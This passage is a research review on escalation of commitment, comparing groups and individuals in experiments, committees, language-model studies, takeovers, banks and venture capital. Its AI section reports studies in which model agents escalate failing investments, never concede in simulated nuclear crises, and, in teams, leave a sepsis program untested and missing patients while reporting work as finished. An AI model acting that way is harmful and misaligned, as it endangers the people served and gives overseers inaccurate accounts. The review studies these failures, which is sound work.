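Kerr and colleagues reviewed research on 15 kinds of bias and found fewer than 30 studies that compared individuals with groups. Groups were more biased than individuals in some studies and less biased in others. Seven of the biases had only one study each, and for sunk costs it was Whyte's 1993 scenario study. They concluded that there can be no general answer to whether groups are more biased than individuals, because the result depends on the size of the group, how biased its members are, how the researcher measures bias and, most of all, how the group combines its members' opinions.

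Majority voting can enlarge or shrink the effect of sunk costs, depending on how often individuals would continue. Suppose 60 per cent of individuals continue a project after earlier spending and 40 per cent continue the same project without it. Five-person groups that follow their majority would continue 68 and 32 per cent of the time, so the effect almost doubles. If the figures for individuals are instead 30 and 10 per cent, the groups would continue 16 and 1 per cent of the time, and the effect shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 15.

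The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. If 45 per cent of individuals continue when there are sunk costs and 10 per cent continue when there are none, the groups would continue 41 per cent and 1 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks that nobody should continue would judge the groups slightly better than the individuals, but someone who measures the effect of sunk costs would judge them worse, because that effect is 40 points for the groups and 35 for the individuals.

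### The median member

*Same Process, Different Outcomes* (Casari, Zhang and Jackson, 2015) compared groups and individuals on an easy and a hard version of the same problem. Participants bid for a company worth one and a half times as much to them as to its owner. A computer played the owner, who alone knew the company's value and accepted any bid at least that high. Buyers tend to overlook that when the owner accepts a bid, the company is probably worth less than they had assumed.

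In the easy version, the company was equally likely to be worth 38, 60, 90, 130 or 240 to its owner. A bid of 60 succeeds only if the company is worth 38, which loses the bidder 3, or 60, which gains 30, so the average profit is (30 − 3)/5 = 5.4. A bid of 90 earns only 2.4 on average, though it looks tempting because the company's average value is about 112. In the hard version there were a hundred possible values, and any bid above 63 lost money on average.

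Everyone bid alone for six rounds. Some then continued alone for another 20 rounds, while the others bid in groups of three. Group members each proposed a bid, chatted for two minutes and then had to agree unanimously on one bid. If they didn't agree, the group made no bid and earned nothing.

On the easy problem, the share of bids at or near the best one rose from 31 per cent, when the future group members were bidding alone, to 52 per cent in the last eight group rounds. People who continued alone stayed at about 35 per cent. On the hard problem, the groups' share fell from 22 to 18 per cent, while the share for people who continued alone rose from 16 to 23. The share of losing bids, however, fell by about 4 points over the 20 rounds for groups and individuals alike. The hard problem had only ten groups, so its results are less certain.

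Casari and colleagues found that when members disagreed, the group's bid was the median proposal, or the one closest to it, in 77 per cent of cases on the easy problem and 68 per cent on the hard one. If one member with the right answer had always been enough to persuade the group, groups would have found the best bid about 66 per cent of the time on the easy problem and 53 per cent on the hard one. They did so 51 and 13 per cent of the time. Following the median helps when most members are roughly right and hurts when most are wrong. Similarly, *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, a study of how people combine uncertain evidence, reports that majority rule pooled members' information well on some problems but failed to reduce their bias on the hardest ones.

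The members of Casari's groups also had a veto, but they hardly used it. Making no bid earned nothing, which was better than losing money, so anyone who saw that the others were about to make a losing bid should have refused to agree. Yet every group reached agreement. When two members proposed a losing bid and the third did not, the losing bid won about three times in four. If the members with sound proposals had always used their veto, losing bids on the easy problem would have fallen from about 10 per cent to 1.5 per cent. So if members give way to the majority before the vote, a unanimity rule prevents fewer losing bids than it could.

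In *Group versus individual decision-making*, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2009) also found that the median member matters most. In their experiment, each member of a five-person group first chose privately for the whole group, and then the group decided together. When the choice was between a safer and a riskier lottery, the group's decision matched the median member's 96 per cent of the time. Whenever more than 60 per cent of individuals preferred one lottery, an even larger share of groups chose it.

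When a group follows its median member, it can look as if discussion has changed people's minds. Suppose five members would add $10 million, $9 million, $8 million, $1 million and nothing to a failing project. Their average is $5.6 million and their median is $8 million, so the group will spend $2.4 million more than its members' average, although nobody has become more enthusiastic. This could explain part of the extra spending that Seibert and Goltz found in groups of three.

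Discussion did make some difference in a second task, in which groups decided how much of a gift to return. When members voted publicly without talking, only the median member's opinion predicted the result. When they could talk, the opinion of the next more selfish member also predicted it. Ambrus and colleagues think some arguments are more persuasive than others. In a meeting about a failing project, "we can't waste all that money" could be one of the more persuasive ones.

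### Voting on whether to back down

The most detailed evidence about decision rules comes from a bluffing game in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025). The game is a simple model of an international crisis. A coin toss makes the first side strong or weak, and only that side knows the result. It can concede, which ends the game, or escalate. If it escalates, the second side can back down or fight. A strong first side wins the fight and a weak one loses it.

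In one of the four payoff settings, a side that concedes or backs down loses 4 points to the other. In a fight, the first side wins or loses 20 points, and the second side wins or loses 8. A strong first side should always escalate. A weak first side that bluffs by escalating gains 4 points if the second side backs down and loses 20 if the second side fights. If the second side fights with probability f, bluffing yields 4 − 24f points on average and conceding yields −4, so the two are equal when f is one third.

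The second side loses 4 by backing down. Fighting costs it the same on average if three-quarters of the opponents who escalate are strong. Since strong opponents always escalate, weak ones must do so a third of the time. In equilibrium, therefore, weak first sides bluff a third of the time and second sides fight a third of the time. If conceding costs a, and a fight adds s to the first side's stakes and r to the second side's, the general formulas are

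chance that a weak first side escalates = r/(2a + r)

chance that the second side fights = 2a/(2a + s).

Kim and colleagues ran 19 sessions with students in California. Each side was one person in eight sessions and a team of five in the other eleven. Team members voted at the same time, without discussion. Six team sessions used majority rule, and five used a unanimity rule under which a team escalated or fought unless all five members voted against it. Everyone played ten rounds in each payoff setting, and teams had new members every round. The table shows how often individuals and each type of team chose the aggressive option.

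| Setting (a, s, r) | Decision | Equilibrium | Individuals | Majority teams | Unanimity teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 5 | Weak first side escalates | 20% | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| | Second side fights | 80% | 72% | 77% | 100% |
| 4, 16, 4 | Weak first side escalates | 33% | 32% | 13% | 32% |
| | Second side fights | 33% | 59% | 42% | 92% |
| 3, 15, 15 | Weak first side escalates | 71% | 39% | 24% | 49% |
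| | Second side fights | 29% | 34% | 19% | 55% |
| 4, 4, 16 | Weak first side escalates | 67% | 75% | 72% | 70% |
| | Second side fights | 67% | 39% | 46% | 85% |

Getting all five votes is harder than getting a majority, and the second sides behaved much as this predicts. Teams that needed all five votes to back down fought more often than majority-rule teams in every setting, by 23 to 50 percentage points.

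Kim and colleagues conclude that unanimity had the opposite effect on weak first sides and made them escalate less, but this is true only of individual votes, which favoured escalation less often under unanimity in all four settings. The two kinds of team escalated about equally often in two settings, and the unanimity teams escalated at least twice as often in the other two.

In the second setting, for example, majority teams bluffed 13 per cent of the time and unanimity teams 32 per cent. If members voted independently, about 27 per cent of them voted to bluff under majority rule and only about 7 per cent under unanimity. Unanimity made members more cautious, and with good reason, because their opponents now fought 92 per cent of the time and a bluff lost about 18 points on average, compared with 4 for conceding. But their teams still bluffed more often, because a single vote to bluff out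 of five was enough to commit the team.

Kim and colleagues calculated what each option would have earned against opponents' actual behaviour, and estimated how strongly choices followed the difference. Teams' choices followed it about one and a half times as strongly as individuals' did, under either voting rule. When both options paid the same, the estimates imply that majority teams chose the aggressive one 44 per cent of the time and unanimity teams 82 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for individuals.

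Yet the teams were no closer to equilibrium than individuals. Averaged over the table's eight rows, individuals and majority teams were both 19 percentage points away from it, and unanimity teams were 23 points away. Equilibrium play is the best response only when opponents also play the equilibrium, so a team that reacts sensibly to opponents who bluff too much will move away from it.

Kim and colleagues explain the results with a team equilibrium model, in which members agree on the payoffs on average but each has a private, random leaning towards one option. Members vote accordingly, the voting rule turns the votes into a decision, and both sides anticipate this. With one adjustable number, the model correctly predicted whether behaviour would be above or below the standard equilibrium in 21 of 24 cases. In 12 of the 24, the prediction did not depend on that number, and all 12 predictions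 were right. The standard equilibrium fitted the data worse than assuming that every choice was a coin toss.

The comparison between individuals and teams is less well controlled than the one between the two voting rules, because six of the eight individual sessions were online during the pandemic and all but one of the team sessions were in a laboratory. Each round started afresh, so nobody had earlier spending to justify. Kim and colleagues tested only the version of unanimity that favours fighting. If all five members had to vote for a fight, we would expect teams to back down much more often.

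Curseu, Schruijer and Fodor (2016), in *Decision rules, escalation of commitment and sensitivity to framing in group decision-making*, tested how decision rules affect escalation among 233 professionals with project management experience. They compared a collaborative rule, under which members usually decide together, with a consultative one, under which a leader usually decides after hearing everyone's opinion. Collaborative groups escalated more than consultative groups when the earlier investment was money, but less when it was time. They were also less affected by whether the problem mentioned gains or losses. The reversal between money and time is hard to explain, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

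### Committees that must wait for agreement

A committee that needs consensus but can't reach it may keep arguing until somebody gives in. Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos (2019), in *Voting as a War of Attrition*, studied this with 207 students in Southampton. In each committee of three, two members preferred one option and the third preferred the other. Each member privately learned how much winning was worth to them, from 1 to 60 points. Each member then lost one point per second until they gave up. An option lost when its last supporter gave up.

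The case for such a procedure is that people who care more will wait longer. If stopping a project matters a great deal to one member and the other two slightly prefer to continue, a majority vote does not reflect the difference. The experiment partly supports this. Waiting produced choices worth between 26 and 28 points to their supporters on average, compared with 24 to 26 under a simple majority vote. But each committee lost 7 to 10 points by waiting, so an immediate vote would have left its members 5 to 8 points better off. Kwiek and colleagues note that the members' own losses may matter little if the decision affects many outsiders, as when cardinals elect a pope.

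The lone member, who would never win a majority vote, won 33 per cent of the time when nobody knew who supported what and 41 per cent when everyone knew. A lone member knows that giving up means losing, while each of the other two can hope that their ally will hold out. A minute of chat among all three members cut the average waiting cost from 9.8 points to 6.5. When only the two allies could chat, the cost was 8.9, but the committees chose the more valuable option more often.

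Members did not seem to stay in because of the time they had already lost. When they knew nothing about the others' support, the average waiting cost was 7.3 points, close to the 7.7 that theory predicts. The costs were small, though, and nobody had a reputation at stake.

In a real committee, the person who holds out longest may be the one who started the project. Suppose continuing is worth 30 to her and stopping is worth 10 to each of two colleagues. She will probably outlast them. The committee gains from this if the 30 reflects what she knows about the product, but if it reflects how embarrassed she would be to see the project fail, consensus gives the most influence to the person who most needs to justify past decisions. The project may also continue and keep spending money while the committee argues.

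### When one vote can block a stop

Majority rule can also leave a committee stuck. *An iterative economic modeling approach to unveil the dark side* (Montecinos-Pearce, Rodrigo and Duran, 2020) presents the model of escalating committees that Esade summarised. The model adapts the Byzantine generals problem from computer science, in which the generals of a scattered army must agree on a plan by sending messages, although some of them may be traitors. In the model, the traitors are committee members who have their own reasons for continuing.

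A simple calculation, separate from the model, helps show why the size of the loyal majority matters. Suppose a committee of five votes on a project that should end, and disloyal members always vote to continue. Each loyal member reads the evidence correctly 80 per cent of the time. With three loyal members, all three must vote to stop, which happens 51 per cent of the time. With four, any three are enough, and the committee stops 82 per cent of the time.

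In the model, members also consider how others will act on their messages and votes, and the result is more extreme. A committee with the smallest possible majority of loyal members never stops escalating by itself. According to Esade, negative feedback from someone outside the committee can end the escalation. The model assumes that members reason carefully about each other's motives, but the people in Casari's groups, who left vetoes unused, did not always seem to do this.

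## Language models deciding alone and in groups

Comparing groups with individuals properly takes hundreds or thousands of people, which is one reason the evidence is limited. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can repeat the same task thousands of times at little cost, alone or in conversation with each other. Their decisions also matter in their own right, because companies now let AI agents (language models that act through software tools) do parts of real projects.

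Barkett and colleagues ran 6,500 trials across Staw's task and three variations of it on o4-mini, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. They found that the model decided sensibly when alone but escalated almost every time in pairs of equals. The evidence is much better for the first finding than for the second.

### One model alone

In the first 2,000 trials, o4-mini played the financial executive. It made the first investment itself in half of them and took over from a predecessor in the other half. A model can't sign its name on the case materials, so Barkett and colleagues told the executive who had made the first investment that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. The table shows how much of the $20 million o4-mini gave to the originally funded division, and how much people gave in the online replication by Dhanda and colleagues.

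| Situation | o4-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news, own first choice | $4.65m | $8.4m |
| Bad news, inherited choice | $5.18m | $7.0m |
| Good news, own first choice | $14.41m | $11.5m |
| Good news, inherited choice | $14.19m | $9.0m |

The model reacted to the division's results much more strongly than people did. After bad news, responsibility made it give the division slightly less, which is the opposite of escalation. The threat to its job may explain this, since a worried executive has good reason to drop a failing division.

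In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. In the 500 trials where the vice-president wanted to put more into a failing division, the model never agreed. The other results are harder to interpret, because the model supported reinvesting in a successful division only 5.6 per cent of the time, although it had given successful divisions most of the money when it decided for itself.

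Thousands of trials with o4-mini measure very precisely how it responds to these prompts (the written instructions a model receives). They are not like thousands of participants, though, because they all come from one model. They can't show how other models would respond, or how o4-mini would respond to a different story.

### Two agents together

The pair study had 500 trials, all with bad news about an investment the agents were responsible for. In each trial, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages before the decision. In 251 trials they were equals who decided jointly, and 249 of those pairs escalated (99.2 per cent). In the other 249 trials one agent decided and the other only advised, and the decider escalated in 115 (46.2 per cent).

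No agent did this version of the task alone, so the study can't show that pairs escalate more than individuals. Barkett and colleagues don't state how much money counted as escalation. If the cut-off was half the budget, a pair that gave the failing division $11 million would have counted the same as one that gave it the whole budget. With that cut-off, the lone model in the first study would never have escalated, since it never gave its own failing choice more than $8 million.

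The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The results table gives the average share of money going to Consumer Products as 0.462 for one arrangement and 0.992 for the other, which are the same figures as the escalation rates. Those shares would average about 73 per cent, but the paper reports an overall average of 48.7 per cent. It also says that each arrangement should have produced about 68 escalations if rank made no difference. With 364 escalations in total, the right figure is about 182, and 68 is the expected number of pairs that did not escalate. The discussion describes the model's decisions in the first three studies, including this one, as rational, despite the 99.2 per cent escalation rate in one arrangement. These may all be writing errors, but until somebody reruns the study, the 99.2 per cent is too uncertain to rely on.

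The result would also be hard to explain. If both agents prefer the healthy division when they decide alone, no voting rule can make them nearly always fund the failing one as a pair, so the conversation itself would have to change their preferences. This is possible, since *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that a deciding agent gives way to majorities, apparent experts and dominant speakers among the agents it consults. But this finding explains only why two agents would agree, and doesn't explain why they would choose the worse division.

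### A role with something to lose

For the last 2,000 trials, Barkett and colleagues told the model that it was a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for over two decades. The division was declining while another gained momentum. The vice-president's stock options depended on the failing division, his job was insecure, he was getting divorced and he had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave the failing division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget.

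Much of this may not be escalation. Someone whose stock options depend on a division gains by funding it, whatever happened in the past, like the chief executive in the opening section who would lose a bonus by stopping. No version of the prompt left out the options or the long history, so we can't tell which part of the story mattered. The prompt also described the role as a leader confronting sunk costs.

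The published quartiles imply that at least a quarter of the trials gave the failing division exactly 64.61 per cent and at least another quarter gave it exactly 83.60 per cent. The 2,000 trials therefore look more like two answers repeated many times than separate judgements. Still, the study shows that a company can get a model to favour a failing project by writing the wrong job description.

### Newer models

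Later tests of other models give mixed results. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, short stories about failing projects, with and without a sentence about earlier spending. Adding the sentence changed how often the model chose to continue by less than two percentage points in every version, compared with about 35 points for people. Bose also cites a study by Pagliaro in which the effect was weak or negligible in all eight models tested.

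A model may behave differently if it recognises a famous experiment. Bose also ran Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which other people confidently give a wrong answer to an easy question. gpt-oss-120B never went along with the wrong answer when the prompt didn't mention the experiment, but it did so 83 per cent of the time when the prompt named it. Barkett and colleagues kept the division names and dates from Staw's case, which psychology textbooks have described for decades, so o4-mini's responses may partly reflect descriptions of the study in its training data.

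Models do worse when they have to discover for themselves that a path is failing. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked agents to answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. Some agents started with a record of ten earlier steps along a line of enquiry that could not lead to the answer, and others with a record of ten steps through irrelevant documents. Eight of the nine models were less likely to switch to the productive line after the dead end than after the irrelevant documents. For seven of them the drop was between 4 and 17 percentage points, including 15 for Anthropic's Opus 5, while for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next switching fell from 87 per cent to 23.5 per cent.

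Self-justification doesn't seem to be the cause. In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu described the same dead-end work either as the agent's own or as another assistant's, and found no detectable difference in any model. The agents may simply have continued the pattern they saw in the record. This explanation is closer to the inertia of belief that Biyalogorsky and colleagues found in managers than to Staw's account. It may also explain why Bose found nothing, since Bose told the model in the stories that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so the model only had to use information it already had.

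Models also differ a lot from one another. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a task that measures how long people stick with a goal they should abandon. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people, while other models were at the extremes.

### Contests and crises

Very few studies have put language models into contests where the losers also pay. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), no published study had compared models with people in lottery contests or all-pay auctions by May 2026.

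In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), pairs of models played a war of attrition for a prize of v = 5, and each period of fighting cost each side c = 2. The formula q = c/v suggests that each side should have a roughly 40 per cent chance of quitting in each period, so almost every game should end within five periods. The models tended to finish early, but in a notable share of games both sides surrendered at once, often close to the forced end at period 30. Some of this was a technical fault, because the software treated an unusable answer as a decision to continue. After further training, the mutual surrenders disappeared and more games ended with one side conceding.

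The largest recent experiment on a dollar auction used a different sort of AI, a program trained on human bidding. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had 1,395 people bid in real time for 100 points, over 30 rounds, against either this program or another person. In the typical pair, the price averaged 50 points, but in 14 per cent of pairs it averaged more than the prize was worth. Whoever the opponent really was, telling people that they were, or might be, facing a human raised the typical price by 6.7 points, and telling them that they might be facing a machine trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8.

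Bidders could also raise their own bid when they were ahead, and these raises made up just over half of what the typical participant added to the price. A bidder who is ahead has no losing bid to rescue, though they may be trying to scare off the rival. Much of the bidding in dollar auctions may therefore have nothing to do with sunk costs.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers in 21 simulated international crises. The models could choose anything from surrender to a full nuclear launch. Under pressure they sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever conceded or withdrew. They may have been escalating their commitment or trying to build a reputation, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

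*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) used a much simpler game, in which each player repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing and a single attack started a war. The main measure was whether a game ended in war, which depends on the number of players as well as how hostile they are. Suppose each player independently has a 40 per cent chance of attacking at some point. War would then break out in 64 per cent of two-player games and 78 per cent of three-player games, even though the players are equally aggressive in both.

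In all of these crises, a single model played each side, so they don't show whether a team of models would back down sooner. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) comes closer to testing this by comparing six models, each acting alone, with groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models' choices resembled the students' in the first round but diverged in later rounds, which is when escalation happens and a close match would matter most.

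### Models as substitutes for human groups

The most careful comparison is by Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They started from an experiment on foreign-policy decisions with 760 people deciding alone, 406 groups of equals and 365 groups with a leader. They then gave the same tasks to copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with the profile of a survey respondent. One task described a choice in terms of either lives lost or lives saved. Describing it as lives lost led both people and models to take more risks, whether they decided alone, as equals or under a leader. Across the three tasks, the effects in model groups and human groups were in the same direction in five of six comparisons.

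The models' results matched the human results only in direction. On two of the three tasks, members of model groups agreed with each other more than members of human groups did. When Zhu and colleagues combined the models' answers with small, unrepresentative samples of people, their estimates were less accurate on average than those from the people alone. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) also found too much agreement among models.

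Disagreement matters for escalation because a group can only correct a mistake if at least one member sees it. If five people each independently have a 30 per cent chance of spotting a trap, at least one of them usually will, but five copies of a model that always make the same judgement still have only a 30 per cent chance, however long they talk. Model groups may also lack the choice shift that Seibert and Goltz used to explain why human groups escalated over repeated decisions. In the basic version of the discussions simulated in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), opinions moved by an average of only 0.09 of a scale point, in the opposite direction.

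Experiments with models can suggest which experiments to run on people, but they can't settle whether human groups escalate more than individuals. A model has no savings or career at stake, and a role description only makes it write as if it did. If Barkett and colleagues' result for pairs held up, it would describe how copies of o4-mini talk to each other.

### Who checks the whole project

The results matter more directly for companies that let teams of agents do the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the job among eight programmers. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

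One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while staying within the budget would mean treating at most 14 people. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to miss.

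Teams sacrificed the patients more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 and only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. But when the job was a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone therefore gives little idea of how a team of copies will behave.

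Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which Wallach and colleagues proposed for groups of students. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether anyone had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents outscored teams by 24 points, but by only 4 points after adjusting for these three behaviours. This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. On the recommender, the same behaviours explained only about 16 per cent of the gap.

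Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. The researchers tried having agents review each other's work, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, and making them report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis job. Teams did best when one programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anybody's code, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. On the sepsis job, teams with both changes scored 32 points higher than ordinary teams and did at least as well as single agents. The combination also helped on the recommender, though for one model it closed only part of the gap.

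The agents in these jobs had no earlier spending to justify, so the jobs did not test escalation. But a failing project could continue for the same reason. An agent that only builds its own part will not find out that the whole doesn't work, and a manager of eight such agents may receive eight reports of finished work. If the next agents start from those records, Xiao and Yu's results suggest they will be slower to try something else, even though they had no part in the original choice.

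## Evidence from firms, banks and investors

A student who gives $20 million of a fictional company's money to a failing division loses nothing if it fails. The head of a real company loses something, but usually far less than the shareholders do, and she may get most of the credit if the project succeeds. Real organisations might therefore waste money on failing projects without anyone making a sunk-cost error, and it helps to estimate that waste before looking for such errors.

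### Leaders who pay part of the cost

In the war of attrition, each side quits at a rate that makes the other side indifferent between staying and leaving. Suppose the leaders on both sides personally bear only a fraction a of the cost, but value the prize as if all of it were theirs. This is a small extension of the standard model, not a finding from any field study. One more period now costs a leader a × c instead of c, so in the symmetric equilibrium

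q × v = a × c, which gives q = ac/v.

The contest lasts v/(2ac) periods on average. The two organisations together still pay 2c per period, so their total expected spending is v/a. The table shows the results for a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per period.

| Leaders' share of the cost | Chance that a side quits in each period | Average length in periods | Average total spending | Chance that each side spends more than the prize is worth |
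|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 50 | 100 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 200 | 37% |
| 25% | 0.25% | 200 | 400 | 61% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 | 82% |

When leaders bear a quarter of the cost, the two sides together spend four times the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 100, each leader pays 50 on average and has an even chance of winning, so she breaks even, just as a sole owner would. Shareholders or taxpayers pay the other 300 of the 400 spent.

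The result assumes that leaders value the whole prize. If a leader gets a fraction b of it, total spending is v × b/a. For a chief executive who owns 2 per cent of the company and cares only about her shares, b and a are equal, so she behaves like a sole owner. She has reason to overspend when winning also brings her benefits that she doesn't share with the other owners, such as a bonus, fame or a place in history.

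It also depends on both sides having such leaders. If only one side's leaders bear a quarter of the cost, the same kind of equilibrium gives total spending of 160, and those leaders win only a fifth of the time. Levin noticed the same odd result when one side values the prize more. He thought it more realistic that the side bearing its full cost would give up at once, in which case nothing is wasted.

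In a lottery contest the effect is smaller but still large. Each side spends v/(4a) instead of v/4, where v is the value of the prize and a is the share of the cost that the leader bears. For a prize of 100, leaders who bear a quarter of the cost would spend 100 each, while sole owners would spend 25 each.

None of these leaders cares about money already spent. To find a sunk-cost effect in real organisations, researchers need something that changed how much a company had spent without changing anything else.

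### A takeover that became more expensive by chance

A company that pays more for something usually wanted it more, so it would be slower to give it up even if the price itself had no effect. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) avoids this problem by looking at takeovers in which the price changed after the buyer had committed to the deal.

In some takeovers the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. Suppose it agrees to pay 2 million shares worth $50 each, or $100 million. The deal takes about three months to complete. If the whole stock market rises during that time and the buyer's shares reach $54, the buyer pays $108 million under the same agreement. Guenzel compared takeovers from the same year, using only the part of the price change that came from the market as a whole, and checked whether the buyers later sold the businesses they had bought.

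The theory behind the test is simple. Suppose the business is worth Z to any other owner and Z + X to this one, where X is what the company gains or loses by running it. Someone who ignores sunk costs sells when X is below zero. Now suppose selling also hurts, in proportion κ to the price C that the company paid. This manager sells only when

X < −κC.

If κ is 0.05 and the price was $100 million, she keeps the business until keeping it costs the company more than $5 million. If the price had risen by chance to $108 million, she would keep it until the cost passed $5.4 million.

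The sample contained 279 American takeovers that ended in a sale and a matched set that did not. The median price was $99 million. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of price changes cut the rate at which companies sold the business by 8 to 9 per cent. If 100 out of every 1,000 such businesses would otherwise be sold in a year, about 91 or 92 would be sold instead. Financial distress in the acquired business's industry raised the rate by almost half. The sunk-cost effect is therefore real but modest, roughly in line with the better experiments on individuals.

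Market movements in the months just after completion, when the price could no longer change, did not predict sales of acquired businesses. Neither did movements before completion in deals that fixed the price in dollars. Both results are evidence against the possibility that a rising market makes companies keep their acquisitions for some reason other than having paid more. Guenzel acknowledges that these checks can't exclude every side effect of paying more, but a rival explanation would also have to account for what happened when the chief executive left.

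The same rise in price cut the rate of sales by 13 per cent while the chief executive who had made the deal was still in charge. Under a successor it cut the rate by 7 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the chief executive who made the deal rather than from the company. This fits Staw's idea of self-justification, although some of the effect may have persisted through the board, which had also approved the purchase.

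Guenzel also tested whether chief executives were protecting their careers, since a board that dislikes waste might punish them for selling at a loss. The effect was no stronger among younger chief executives, who have more career left to protect. It was about twice as large in the smallest quarter of companies (16 per cent) as in the largest (8 per cent). Guenzel interprets this as evidence that less sophisticated managers make the mistake more often, since bigger companies tend to hire better-educated and better-paid ones. The difference could equally arise because bigger companies have more people reviewing the decision, which would be a point in favour of groups, but the study wasn't designed to separate the two explanations.

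The cost of the delay is less clear. Guenzel estimates that the companies whose purchase price had risen sold about 87 days later on average than they otherwise would have, and that their shares underperformed their industry's by 3.9 per cent over that time. Poor performance may have prompted the sale, though, so the 3.9 per cent figure is only suggestive. A shortage of money seems to limit the effect, which was 13 per cent among companies with easy access to finance and 6 per cent among those without it.

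### Banks with new managers

Banks give researchers a long record of decisions about failing investments. A bank sets money aside, called a provision, when it expects a loan to go bad, and writes the loan off when it gives up on collecting it. Both steps reduce the bank's profits and amount to admitting that somebody made a bad loan.

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. Loan-loss provisions and write-offs rose after senior managers left, but they didn't predict who would leave. This counts against the simplest objection, that banks fire managers because of bad loans and then recognize the losses.

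Managers still leave for reasons that could affect lending, such as a board's wish to change strategy. Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* avoids much of this problem by studying Indian banks whose chief executives had to retire at a fixed age, however the bank was doing. New chief executives again raised provisions, and also cut lending. Share prices then fell, perhaps because investors learned that the loans were worse than they had thought, or because they disliked the smaller loan book.

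So new managers really do behave differently. It is much harder to say why, because several explanations predict the same thing.

| Why the old manager kept the loan | Why a new manager might drop it |
|---|---|
| Sunk costs: dropping it would mean having wasted the money and been wrong | Didn't make the loan and feels the loss less |
| Optimism: still thinks the borrower will recover | Never shared the hope |
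| Private information: knows something good about the borrower that isn't in the files | Doesn't know it, and drops a sound loan |
| Career incentives: the loss would count against the old manager | Can blame the loss on the old manager, and look good if some of the money comes back |

In the third row, the old manager was right and the bank loses by replacing them. Guenzel's design can separate these explanations because a chance rise in a past price carries no information about the business. A retirement, even a well-timed one, changes the manager's feelings, beliefs, knowledge and incentives all at once.

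*Credit and Punishment* (Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli, 2017) traced nearly 1,500 bankers at large corporate lenders between 1994 and 2014 and found that they were more likely to leave their bank after a default, bankruptcy or downgrade among their loans. This risk can give a banker a reason to lend more to a struggling borrower. Suppose she has a 30 per cent chance of losing her job if the borrower defaults now. If she lends more, the borrower has a one in five chance of recovering, and if it doesn't recover, she has a 35 per cent chance of losing her job later. Lending more reduces her overall risk to 0.8 × 35 = 28 per cent, even if the bank expects to lose most of the new money.

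Accounting rules can have the same effect. *Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending* (2025) describes how Indian banks could restructure a loan during the global financial crisis without classing it as non-performing, so giving a struggling borrower easier terms did not hurt the bank's reported profits. A bank has less reason to acknowledge a bad loan if it can postpone reporting the loss.

*Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined commercial lending decisions and found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation. But some lenders avoided these measures by refusing to downgrade a borrower's risk rating, and then committed more to the same borrower. People have a reason to report less bad news when reporting it triggers such measures. A bank's own records may therefore understate escalation where it is worst, which is a problem for every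 study that relies on them.

### Venture capital and the pressure of partners

Venture capital firms invest in young companies in rounds so that they can stop if a company disappoints. They are experienced, compete with each other and profit from being right, so they should be the most likely to avoid escalation.

Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, combined interviews with records of American venture capital investments from 1989 to 2004. Firms became less likely to end an investment the more rounds they had taken part in. This alone is little evidence of escalation, because weak companies drop out early and the survivors should deserve more patience. But Guler also found evidence that expected returns fell from round to round, so the strength of the surviving companies does not seem to explain the firms' growing reluctance to stop.

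Guler's explanation has more to do with groups than with individual psychology. At venture capital firms, a committee usually has to approve each funding round, and the firms invest alongside others partly to get a second opinion. She argues that these safeguards introduce politics within the firm and among co-investors, which can lead the firm to keep investing regardless of the expected return.

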